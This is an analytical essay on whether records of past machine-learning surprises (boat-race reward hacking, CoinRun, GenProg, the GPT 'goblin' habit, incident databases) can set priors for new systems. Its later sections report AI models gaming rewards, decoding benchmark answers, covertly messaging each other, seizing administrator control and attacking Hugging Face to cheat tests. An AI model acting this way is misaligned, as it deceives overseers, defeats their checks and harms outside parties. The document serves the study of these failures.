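# Base rates of unanticipated behaviour in past machine learning systems as priors for new systems

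## What is being estimated: base rates, priors and unanticipated behaviour

Developers train machine learning systems on data or rewards rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and they find out what a system does largely by running it. Often it does something they had not predicted. Researchers have collected such cases for years, and these collections are now used to argue that because past systems misbehaved in unforeseen ways, the next one probably will too. The strength of that argument depends first on exactly what is being estimated.

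*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-cited case. OpenAI had trained an agent to play the video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The team had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The trained agent drove to an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

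Suppose the same team trains an agent on another game the following week. The probability the team gives to a similar failure before testing the new agent is a prior. A natural source for that prior is a base rate, the share of members of some class that show the feature in question. To calculate it, the team needs a reference class and a denominator. The reference class is the set of past systems, runs or deployments whose base rate the team applies to the new agent. The denominator is the number of cases in which the behaviour could have occurred and somebody would have noticed. If the team had trained agents on 40 games and three of the agents had exploited the score, the base rate would be 3 in 40. OpenAI described one game and gave no count of the others.

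The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, also lists the boat race and classifies it as unintentional, with the AI as the main cause. Catalogues like this one record cases of unanticipated behaviour but do not count the systems that showed none, so they supply only the numerator of a base rate. Even the numerator needs careful interpretation, because surprising runs are probably more likely than dull ones to be written up, a bias known as selective reporting.

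### The kinds of behaviour in the record

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a simulated robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised the bottom face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

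Reward hacking here means specification gaming aimed at a training reward or a test's scoring. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use the term only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploit of an evaluation. In one of the paper's tests, a language model had to answer a batch of tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. The scoring code checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that code and then made up a summary of the missing article.

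*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. So almost any imperfect reward leaves room for hacking. The theorem doesn't show how often training will lead to hacking, which is what a base rate must estimate.

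Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on the game CoinRun, where the only reward was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level and missed the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from plain breakdown by requiring that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of their agents, which got stuck when they turned its view upside down, had failed to generalise but was not pursuing a wrong goal.

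Emergent behaviour is behaviour that is absent or unmeasurable in smaller or earlier models but appears in larger or later ones, such as multi-step reasoning in language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, hold that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) similarly reports that a model's overall training loss follows predictable laws but its specific capabilities do not. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability may be products of all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if an answer has ten words and counts only when all ten are right, a rise in per-word accuracy from 70 to 95 percent lifts the share of correct answers from about 3 to about 60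 percent (treating the words as independent). A developer who had followed per-word accuracy would have had some warning of the jump.

These terms describe what a system did, or how the behaviour appeared as models grew, but not whether anyone anticipated it. The CoinRun researchers moved the coin to see whether the agent would ignore it, so their result confirmed a suspicion. By contrast, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports a case that the researchers had not designed. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they swapped in a bot that took the wrong order, the agent kept following, although its reward was now negative. Some unanticipated behaviour is not a failure. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised expert players and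 proved pivotal in the game.

### Unanticipated by whom, and as of when

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) defines surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those come from intuition, past experience or theory. It describes surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Whether a behaviour counts as unanticipated therefore depends on whose expectations are used and when, and the boat race shows how much the answer can vary.

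OpenAI's team did not foresee its agent circling in the lagoon, although the wider field had known about circling agents for 18 years. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then nets 1 point, so an agent with no time limit does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

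Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already described "well-known 'bugs'" in such bonuses. Their remedy assigns each state a potential and sets the bonus for a step to the potential of the new state minus that of the old one. When future rewards are not discounted, these bonuses sum to zero around any loop, unlike the points for the boat's targets, and the best policy under the altered reward is also best under the original.

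In June 2016, six months before the post about the boat, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that reward hacking could lead to "coherent but unanticipated behavior", and noted that reinforcement learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. Amodei, who was also one of the people who reported the boat's behaviour, had therefore foreseen it in kind, but the details of the lagoon and its three targets were still a surprise. The boat should therefore be included in a count of behaviours unforeseen in detail, but not in a count of those unforeseen in kind.

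Memory is a poor guide to whether a behaviour was anticipated. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and ask readers to allow for it. They rely on experimenters' reports of their own surprise, which seems reasonable for anecdotes but weak for estimating a frequency. A forecast written in advance is better evidence. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed a list of 20 categories of misbehaviour and a predicted rate for each before they looked at the corresponding data from real use of the language model GPT-5.4. Any behaviour outside such a list was unanticipated by its compilers when they closed it, so nobody has to reconstruct what they had in mind.

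### Four claims that run together

"New systems will behave in ways nobody foresaw" can mean at least four things: a new system will show at least one behaviour its developers did not predict; it will do so in some stated share of its runs; the behaviour will be of a novel type, meaning it fits none of the categories tracked before release; or the behaviour will be severe. People often switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

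Any widely used system is likely to show at least one such behaviour, even if the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs independently with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 1 percent over a thousand conversations and 99.995 percent over a million. With enough conversations, very different rates all make at least one occurrence nearly certain, so a record showing that almost every large system has produced some surprise hardly constrains the rate.

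The choice of denominator can change a rate by orders of magnitude. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings and built a loophole into each one. In one setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. Every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These rates are per run with a loophole present, so they cannot be substituted for rates in ordinary use, or vice versa. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at 35.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

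Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is also the only significant novel type that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 series. OpenAI did not have a category for it at the time. Williams and colleagues nevertheless class it as a form of reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had described in general terms a decade earlier. The more finely a list of known types is divided, the more often new behaviour will count as a novel type, so a forecast about novelty means little unless it specifies the list.

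The claim about severity matters most, but it gets the least support from the others. A new system might have a catastrophic flaw that appears once in 10 million conversations, or it might have no such flaw. In either case, a million test conversations will almost certainly reveal some harmless oddity, so finding one doesn't change the odds between the two hypotheses. The flaw would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in those tests, but it would appear about a hundred times in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues use the same one-in-10-million case to show the limit of their method. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the plain-language account of their study, puts the method's practical lower limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

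Mild cases are evidence about severe ones to the extent that the two share a cause. Clark and Amodei found the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but traced it to the difficulty of stating in full what one wants, which remains when a system controls something more important. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite experiments in which training on gameable rewards increased sabotage of code and of oversight. A longer list of mild failures does little by itself to change an estimate of severe ones, but evidence about what mild failures lead to can change it.

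### Turning a record into a probability

Where the cases do have a denominator, the arithmetic is short. Let p be the unknown rate of failure, and express what one believes about p beforehand as a Beta(a, b) distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with mean a/(a + b) and height proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of k failures in n comparable cases is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters k + a and n − k + b, and its mean is the expected rate for the next case:

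(k + a)/(n + a + b)

In effect the prior acts as a failures and b successes that somebody has already counted.

In an invented example, seven of ten earlier agents showed at least one behaviour that their developers had not predicted by the end of training. Someone who began with every rate equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1), would then expect a rate of 8/12, or 67 percent. A sceptic who began with Beta(2, 18), a fairly firm prior with a mean of 10 percent, would expect 9/30, or 30 percent. Had the record been 70 out of 100, their estimates would be 70 and 60 percent. The estimate depends largely on the prior with ten cases, and much less with a hundred. Williams and colleagues set both a and b to one half, which gives (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that a category with no observed cases gets a small positive rate instead of zero.

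All of this assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Formally, reordering the cases, including the new one, must not change the joint probability of their outcomes. In practice, this means that someone who knew everything about the eleven agents except their behaviour would have no reason to expect more trouble from the eleventh than from the third.

That condition is hard to meet when developers change the technology on purpose. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model in each pair gamed its specification 32 to 170 percent more often. Anyone who knew which model had been through that training would not treat the two as interchangeable. Williams and colleagues similarly caution that their forecasts hold for the mix of conversations they sampled and are not evidence of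 robustness to a step change in what a model can do. More data from old systems does not solve this problem. Seven hundred failures in a thousand old agents would give the old rate to within a few percentage points, but if the next agent differs in some way that matters, the formula will still return 70 percent, with no sign that anything is wrong.

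## The view that past surprises justify expecting new ones

The most direct use of the record of past surprises is to expect new ones. People who argue this way accept that a new system will differ from the old ones in size, architecture and purpose. But they argue that developers still select systems for something they can measure as a proxy for what they want, and that this caused most of the old surprises. A new system made the same way should therefore produce surprises of its own, despite those differences.

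### What the catalogues hold

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps the best-known catalogue of specification gaming, a public spreadsheet to which anyone can submit a case. It held 30 examples when she posted it in April 2018, and contributors had sent in 20 more by the time she reviewed the project. She accepts only clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are just surprising. Krakovna and colleagues put the number at around 60 in April 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet from April 2024, has 62.

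Roughly two dozen of the 62 cases come from evolutionary search, and most of the others come from reinforcement learning. Only one involves a language model, and none is dated after 2021. The original sources range from journal articles to a tweet about a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back.

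Lehman and colleagues cover digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate solutions, varies them at random and breeds from those that score best, often on a "fitness function" written by the experimenter. They sort 32 anecdotes, selected from 90 submissions, into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the score did not match what the experimenter wanted, and "unintended debugging" covers cases where the search exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware. "Exceeded experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that nobody had thought of or believed possible. In one, researchers looked for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked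 on its elbows. "Convergence with biology" covers results that unexpectedly resemble nature, such as a soft robot that crawls like an inchworm.

Only the first two categories contain failures, so the anecdotes are better evidence that search surprises people than that it fails. Seventeen of the 62 entries in the copied spreadsheet describe cases that are also in Lehman and colleagues' catalogue, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

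### How the failures came about

One of the shared cases is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions of them. Its fitness function is the number of tests a version passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each version's output with a correct output stored in a text file. One version deleted the stored files, and the tests then gave every version a perfect score.

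In reinforcement learning, human judgement can replace a written test. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded through human feedback for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person judging it. The fault can also lie in a reward model, a second network trained to predict what humans would approve of. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) cites agents in three Atari games that earned high scores from a frozen reward model but low scores in the game itself. In one, Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model gave reward too early, for a movement that only seemed to lead to picking up a key.

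Unanticipated behaviour also occurs in systems that are not agents. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models were trained to identify pneumonia from labelled chest X-rays. The models had picked out scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Knowing the hospital helped to predict the labels in the training data, but it did not show whether an individual patient had pneumonia.

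OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surprise in a product already in use. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not look especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, particularly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of the traffic.

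The mentions of goblins and gremlins came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI thinks that the behaviour spread beyond the Nerdy personality during training, and that later fine-tuning on the model's own outputs reinforced it. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

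According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, OpenAI published its account after Wired reported on a strange instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Without that publicity, such a harmless habit might never have become public. Williams and colleagues apparently did not count the habit as a significant novel type of misbehaviour.

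### From the cases to a forecast

Proponents of this view point out that unforeseen failures have occurred in evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, supervised learning on labelled data, and language model training. In each case, an automatic process selected for a proxy: tests passed, the approval of someone watching through a camera, agreement with labels, or a score for playful style. A new system will be produced by the same kind of process, so they conclude that it will probably do something that scores well but that its developers neither wanted nor predicted.

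The shared cause supports this conclusion better than the number of cases does. Suppose someone is undecided between two explanations of the boat race: either video games and simulators are full of quirks, or selecting on almost any proxy tends to produce exploits. Another exploit in a video game is about equally likely on both explanations, so fifty more of them would leave the odds roughly where they were. The chest X-rays involve no simulator. Say that a medical classifier has a 5 percent chance of such a failure on the first explanation and a 50 percent chance on the second. Then a single failure raises the probability of the second explanation from 50 to 91 percent. (This assumes that nobody picked out the classifier because it had failed, which is how most cases reach a catalogue.)

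It is less clear that all the cases share a cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with gaps, and notes that the two usually need different repairs, though the boundary is fuzzy. Lehman and colleagues describe an example of a gap from a 1997 experiment on braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The evolved controller applied so much force that the number overflowed in the simulator's memory and came out as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness. Krakovna and colleagues argue, however, that a simulator bug is still a false assumption about the task, and that someone designing a real traffic system could just as easily overlook a flaw in its software.

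Some cases are harder to attribute to a poor choice of proxy. The only language model in *Specification Gaming Examples* produced obscene text because a programming error had reversed the sign of its reward. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward but learned the wrong goal from its training levels. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) accounts for cases like CoinRun by treating the training data as a second proxy, for the world in which the system will operate.

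But a broader definition of the cause is less useful for predicting how any particular system will behave. If every trained system optimises a proxy, so did all those that behaved as planned, and the chance of a surprise given the cause is just the overall base rate, which the catalogues do not supply. The closest thing to a frequency in this literature is the informed judgement of practitioners. Lehman and colleagues call the mismatch between intended and actual selection "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners", and the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", but neither gives a count.

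The mechanism gives a reason to apply a base rate to a new kind of system once someone has measured it. It also suggests that better algorithms would raise the rate. Krakovna and colleagues expect errors in the objective to matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm might find an intricate exploit where a poorer one would end up closer to the intended behaviour.

### One loophole and fifty

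Krakovna has found that people who see a single example of specification gaming often respond that one could simply close the loophole. That response is much harder to defend after fifty examples. Any one loophole can look obvious once somebody has pointed it out, but it is hard to believe that a designer would have thought of all fifty in advance.

Arithmetic partly supports this view. A designer with a 95 percent chance of spotting each loophole, independently of the others, has only about an 8 percent chance of spotting all fifty. However, this calculation is about one designer and fifty loopholes in one system, whereas the past examples come from dozens of separate projects and show that many teams each missed at least one loophole.

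Lehman and colleagues describe several cases in which researchers closed one loophole and then ran into another, which is better evidence that a single system can have many. Petr Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some were tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which fell head first and swung their foot into the air. In another project, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a result with every atom at the same point. They patched their model, and the next result broke a different physical law.

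Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminate the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed the test by luck.

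Ofria eventually found a fix by tracking replication rates along each line of descent, and the teams working with GenProg eventually got properly repaired programs too. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that a better reward model can in principle solve this kind of gaming, and mentions a few cases where researchers have avoided it in practice. The record therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting surprises from early versions of a system than from later ones.

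Researchers can fix an unexpected behaviour only if somebody notices it. Ofria noticed his because a graph that should have stayed flat did not. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had been playing the game for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

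### Imperfection or failure

Lehman and colleagues mention a theoretical result that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This is also true of ordinary software, which engineers manage to make fairly predictable. The result therefore doesn't show that failure is unavoidable, and it can't by itself replace counting cases to estimate how often a trained system will surprise people.

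Maier and colleagues make a more specific argument by dividing the gap between a trained model and the best possible model for the same objective into three parts. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model cannot represent the ideal solution exactly. Estimation error arises because training uses a limited sample of the world, and optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best model for that sample. None of the three can be negative and in practice none is zero, so the model almost surely falls short of its objective. The objective in turn falls short of the developers' intentions, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full.

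All of this can be true of a system that works well. The paper's examples are that a vision model must misclassify some images and a reinforcement learning agent must make some suboptimal choices. Developers expect such errors and routinely measure them. Maier and colleagues rely on Goodhart's law to get from imperfection to failure. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

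The paper calls the proxy score M, the true value of a model to its developers G, and the discrepancy between them ξ = M − G. It represents stronger optimisation by keeping only the models whose M is in the top fraction α and letting α shrink towards zero. The effect on G then seems to depend mainly on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values. In the "benign" regime, G has the heavier tail, so the models with extreme scores are mostly good and optimisation remains useful. As the tail of ξ gets heavier, extreme scores come increasingly from error. In the "weak" regime, the correlation between M and G falls to zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. In the "strong" regime, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the proxy score higher makes the true value worse.

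A toy example shows how much the outcome of a search depends on the kind of error in the proxy. In the first case, every policy has a true value between 0 and 100, and the proxy is never wrong by more than 5 points. However long the search, the policy with the highest proxy score then has a true value within 10 points of the best policy searched. In the second case, one policy in a hundred is instead an exploit with a proxy score of 200 and a true value of 0. A search through 20 random policies has about an 18 percent chance of finding an exploit, and a search through 500 has a chance of more than 99 percent. Both proxies are imperfect, but only the second leads to failure, and a short search would probably not reveal it.

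A developer can't tell which of these situations a new system is in from a proof that every proxy is imperfect, as Maier and colleagues concede. The theorems they use cover particular families of distributions, and working out the tail of ξ would require a formal statement of G, which they consider impossible to give. They describe the strong regime as "a plausible default" for general-purpose systems, because complicated human aims leave so many dimensions along which the discrepancy can grow. This judgement is a reasonable ground for worry, but the theorems do not imply it. They warn in the abstract that gaps nobody has characterised mathematically are indistinguishable from those that lead to collapse under strong optimisation, but by the same reasoning these gaps are also indistinguishable from benign ones.

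The theorems also describe a limit that real training may not approach. Skalse and colleagues observe that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal even under the proxy reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* mentions agents in Elevator Action and two other Atari games that repeated a suboptimal loop to collect a small reward each time. A better optimiser might well have left the loop and played the game. Such cases belong in the catalogues, but they are poor evidence that stronger optimisation makes reward hacking worse.

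### The argument in 2026

Rogero presents the current version of this view. He traces a progression from the boat race, through the goblins, to the AI agents of 2026, and argues that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so his report is advocacy, which may have influenced its choice of cases.

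In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then searched for the answers online and decoded them. It documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In the most serious case, models that OpenAI was training exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the models' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. Like Ofria's organisms, the models found another route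 after one was closed, but this time there were victims outside the laboratory.

These agents and the boat may not illustrate the same mechanism. Rogero himself says that early algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, whereas current models often reason explicitly about how to fool a grader. A model that looks up a benchmark's answers may receive no training reward for doing so. The argument carries over only if earlier training left the model with a general tendency to pursue high scores.

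OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have tested something close to this. They fine-tuned the model o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm prefers, then examined what it did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. The experiment covers only one model, but it supports the shared mechanism better than another dozen anecdotes would, because it tracks the tendency during training instead of inferring it from a finished system.

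Rogero acknowledges that the results are mixed on how often more capable models hack their rewards. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for GPT models. Results from the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same trend, except for Claude models, while those from another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite trend. Someone who knows only that the next model will be more capable therefore cannot confidently predict whether it will hack its rewards more or less often.

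The argument also leaves open how severe new surprises will be. By this account, optimising a proxy led one set of models to a fondness for goblins and another to an attack on a company. Rogero cites Anthropic's experiments on how reward hacking can lead to deception and sabotage, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The experiments do not show how often ordinary training runs produce this result. If the argument is sound, developers should expect unforeseen exploits in many kinds of system, and some will return in a new form after a repair. But the argument does not provide an estimate of what share of new systems will have such exploits, or how many of those systems will do serious harm.

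## The objection from selective reporting, and how to correct for it

A catalogue of surprises leaves out the systems that did what their developers expected. Nobody sends Krakovna reports of boat-racing agents that finished the race, and her rules would exclude them. A critic can therefore accept every entry as true and still deny that the entries support any estimate of how often training goes wrong.

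### Fifty entries, two frequencies

Let N be the number of systems in which a surprise could have occurred, f the share of them that produced one, and a the chance that a surprise, once it has happened, ends up in the catalogue. The expected number of entries K is then

K = N × f × a

A reader of the catalogue knows K, the number of entries, and wants to estimate f, the fraction of systems that behaved unexpectedly. Suppose K is 50. If researchers had trained 10,000 comparable systems (N) and half of the surprises had reached the catalogue (a), f would be 50/(10,000 × 0.5), or 1 percent. If they had trained only 1,000 systems and one surprise in ten had reached it, f would be 50/(1,000 × 0.1), or 50 percent. These values are illustrative, since the catalogues include neither N nor a, but both pairs fit the 50 entries equally well. A developer would plan very differently for a rate of 1 percent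 than for a rate of 50 percent.

Because the reporting rate a cannot exceed 1, the true base rate f must be at least K/N. With 50 entries from 1,000 systems, f is at least 5 percent, however incomplete the reporting is. Calculating this lower bound requires knowing N, and a longer list doesn't necessarily raise it. If the list grows from 50 to 100 entries while the number of systems grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the lower bound falls to 1 percent.

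The record exaggerates the frequency of unanticipated behaviour if a reader treats its entries as typical systems. But dividing the number of entries by the number of systems gives an estimate that is too low by the factor a.

The collection by Lehman and colleagues shows reporting bias in both directions. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, and chose 32 of the stories they received as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so people with a good story had a reason to write in, while those whose experiments had gone to plan had nothing to send. But the organisers also say that most unexpected results are never published, because researchers see them as a distraction from the question they meant to study. Researchers instead fix the bug, change the experiment and tell the story at a conference.

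Lehman and colleagues think the diversity of the anecdotes highlights how common and widespread surprises are in practice. It is good evidence that surprises are widespread, since the anecdotes come from the work of more than 50 researchers, but much weaker evidence that they are common. If only one experiment in a thousand produced a surprise, a field that had run 90,000 experiments could still supply all 90 submissions.

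### Incident databases

Incident databases cover systems in use and have many more entries. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors submit most of its material from the news, and human editors review it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. Neither definition of an incident requires that the developer failed to predict the behaviour, and some entries involve people misusing a system. The counts therefore include much that isn't unanticipated behaviour.

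*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards, or events that could plausibly lead to an incident. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

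The editors have been adding entries even faster since then. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new entries for November 2025 to January 2026 and another 148 for May to July. The numbering ran from 1254 to 1618 over the nine months from November to July, or 365 new entries, about as many as for the whole of 2025. But the editors number entries when they add them, sometimes long after the event. The May to July entries include older reporting and a concentrated collection from Kosovo, so part of the increase reflects where the editors were looking. Our World in Data (2025) also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, that counts for past years change.

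K rose 55 percent, from 233 to 362. The increase could come from more use of AI, more failures per use, or more complete reporting, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts cannot separate the three. Their example is chatbots that encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when a user in the United States seeks support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using survey data, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, they estimate that conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. On these estimates, the share of harmful responses fell from 60 to 33 percent while the entries rose sixfold.

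The estimates are rough. They assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT hold for every other chatbot, and a simulation of the uncertainty gives only 59 percent weight to the conclusion that use rose while the rate of harm fell. Even so, they show how misleading the entries could be on their own. A dozen database entries for an estimated 4 million or so conversations would be a rate of about 3 in a million.

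### Why so few cases arrive

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if each of the six stages let through 70 percent of cases, 12 percent would reach the database, and if each let through half, fewer than 2 percent would.

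The losses also differ between kinds of failure. A shocking chatbot output that goes viral in English has a good chance of inclusion, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country has very little. Suppose 900 systems drift into subtle flattery of their users and 100 produce something shocking, and that a is 1 percent for flattery and 50 percent for shocking output. The database will then hold 9 cases of flattery and 50 of shocking output. Shocking failures make up a tenth of the total but 85 percent of the entries, so anyone who used the database to predict what kind of failure to expect would greatly overestimate the share of shocking ones.

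Journalists do much of this selecting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that incidents in the media are likely to be surprising or controversial, that only a very small fraction of those reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all the reports are in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency, rarely produce a reportable event.

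Media attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but that individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that under-reporting probably dominates heavily, though it offers no measurement. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean either that the failure rate has fallen or that journalists have become less interested in failures.

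Companies often know of failures that nobody else could report. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in those filings. Few laws require them to tell the public more. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law applies only to a handful of frontier developers and the gravest events, and it does not require public disclosure either.

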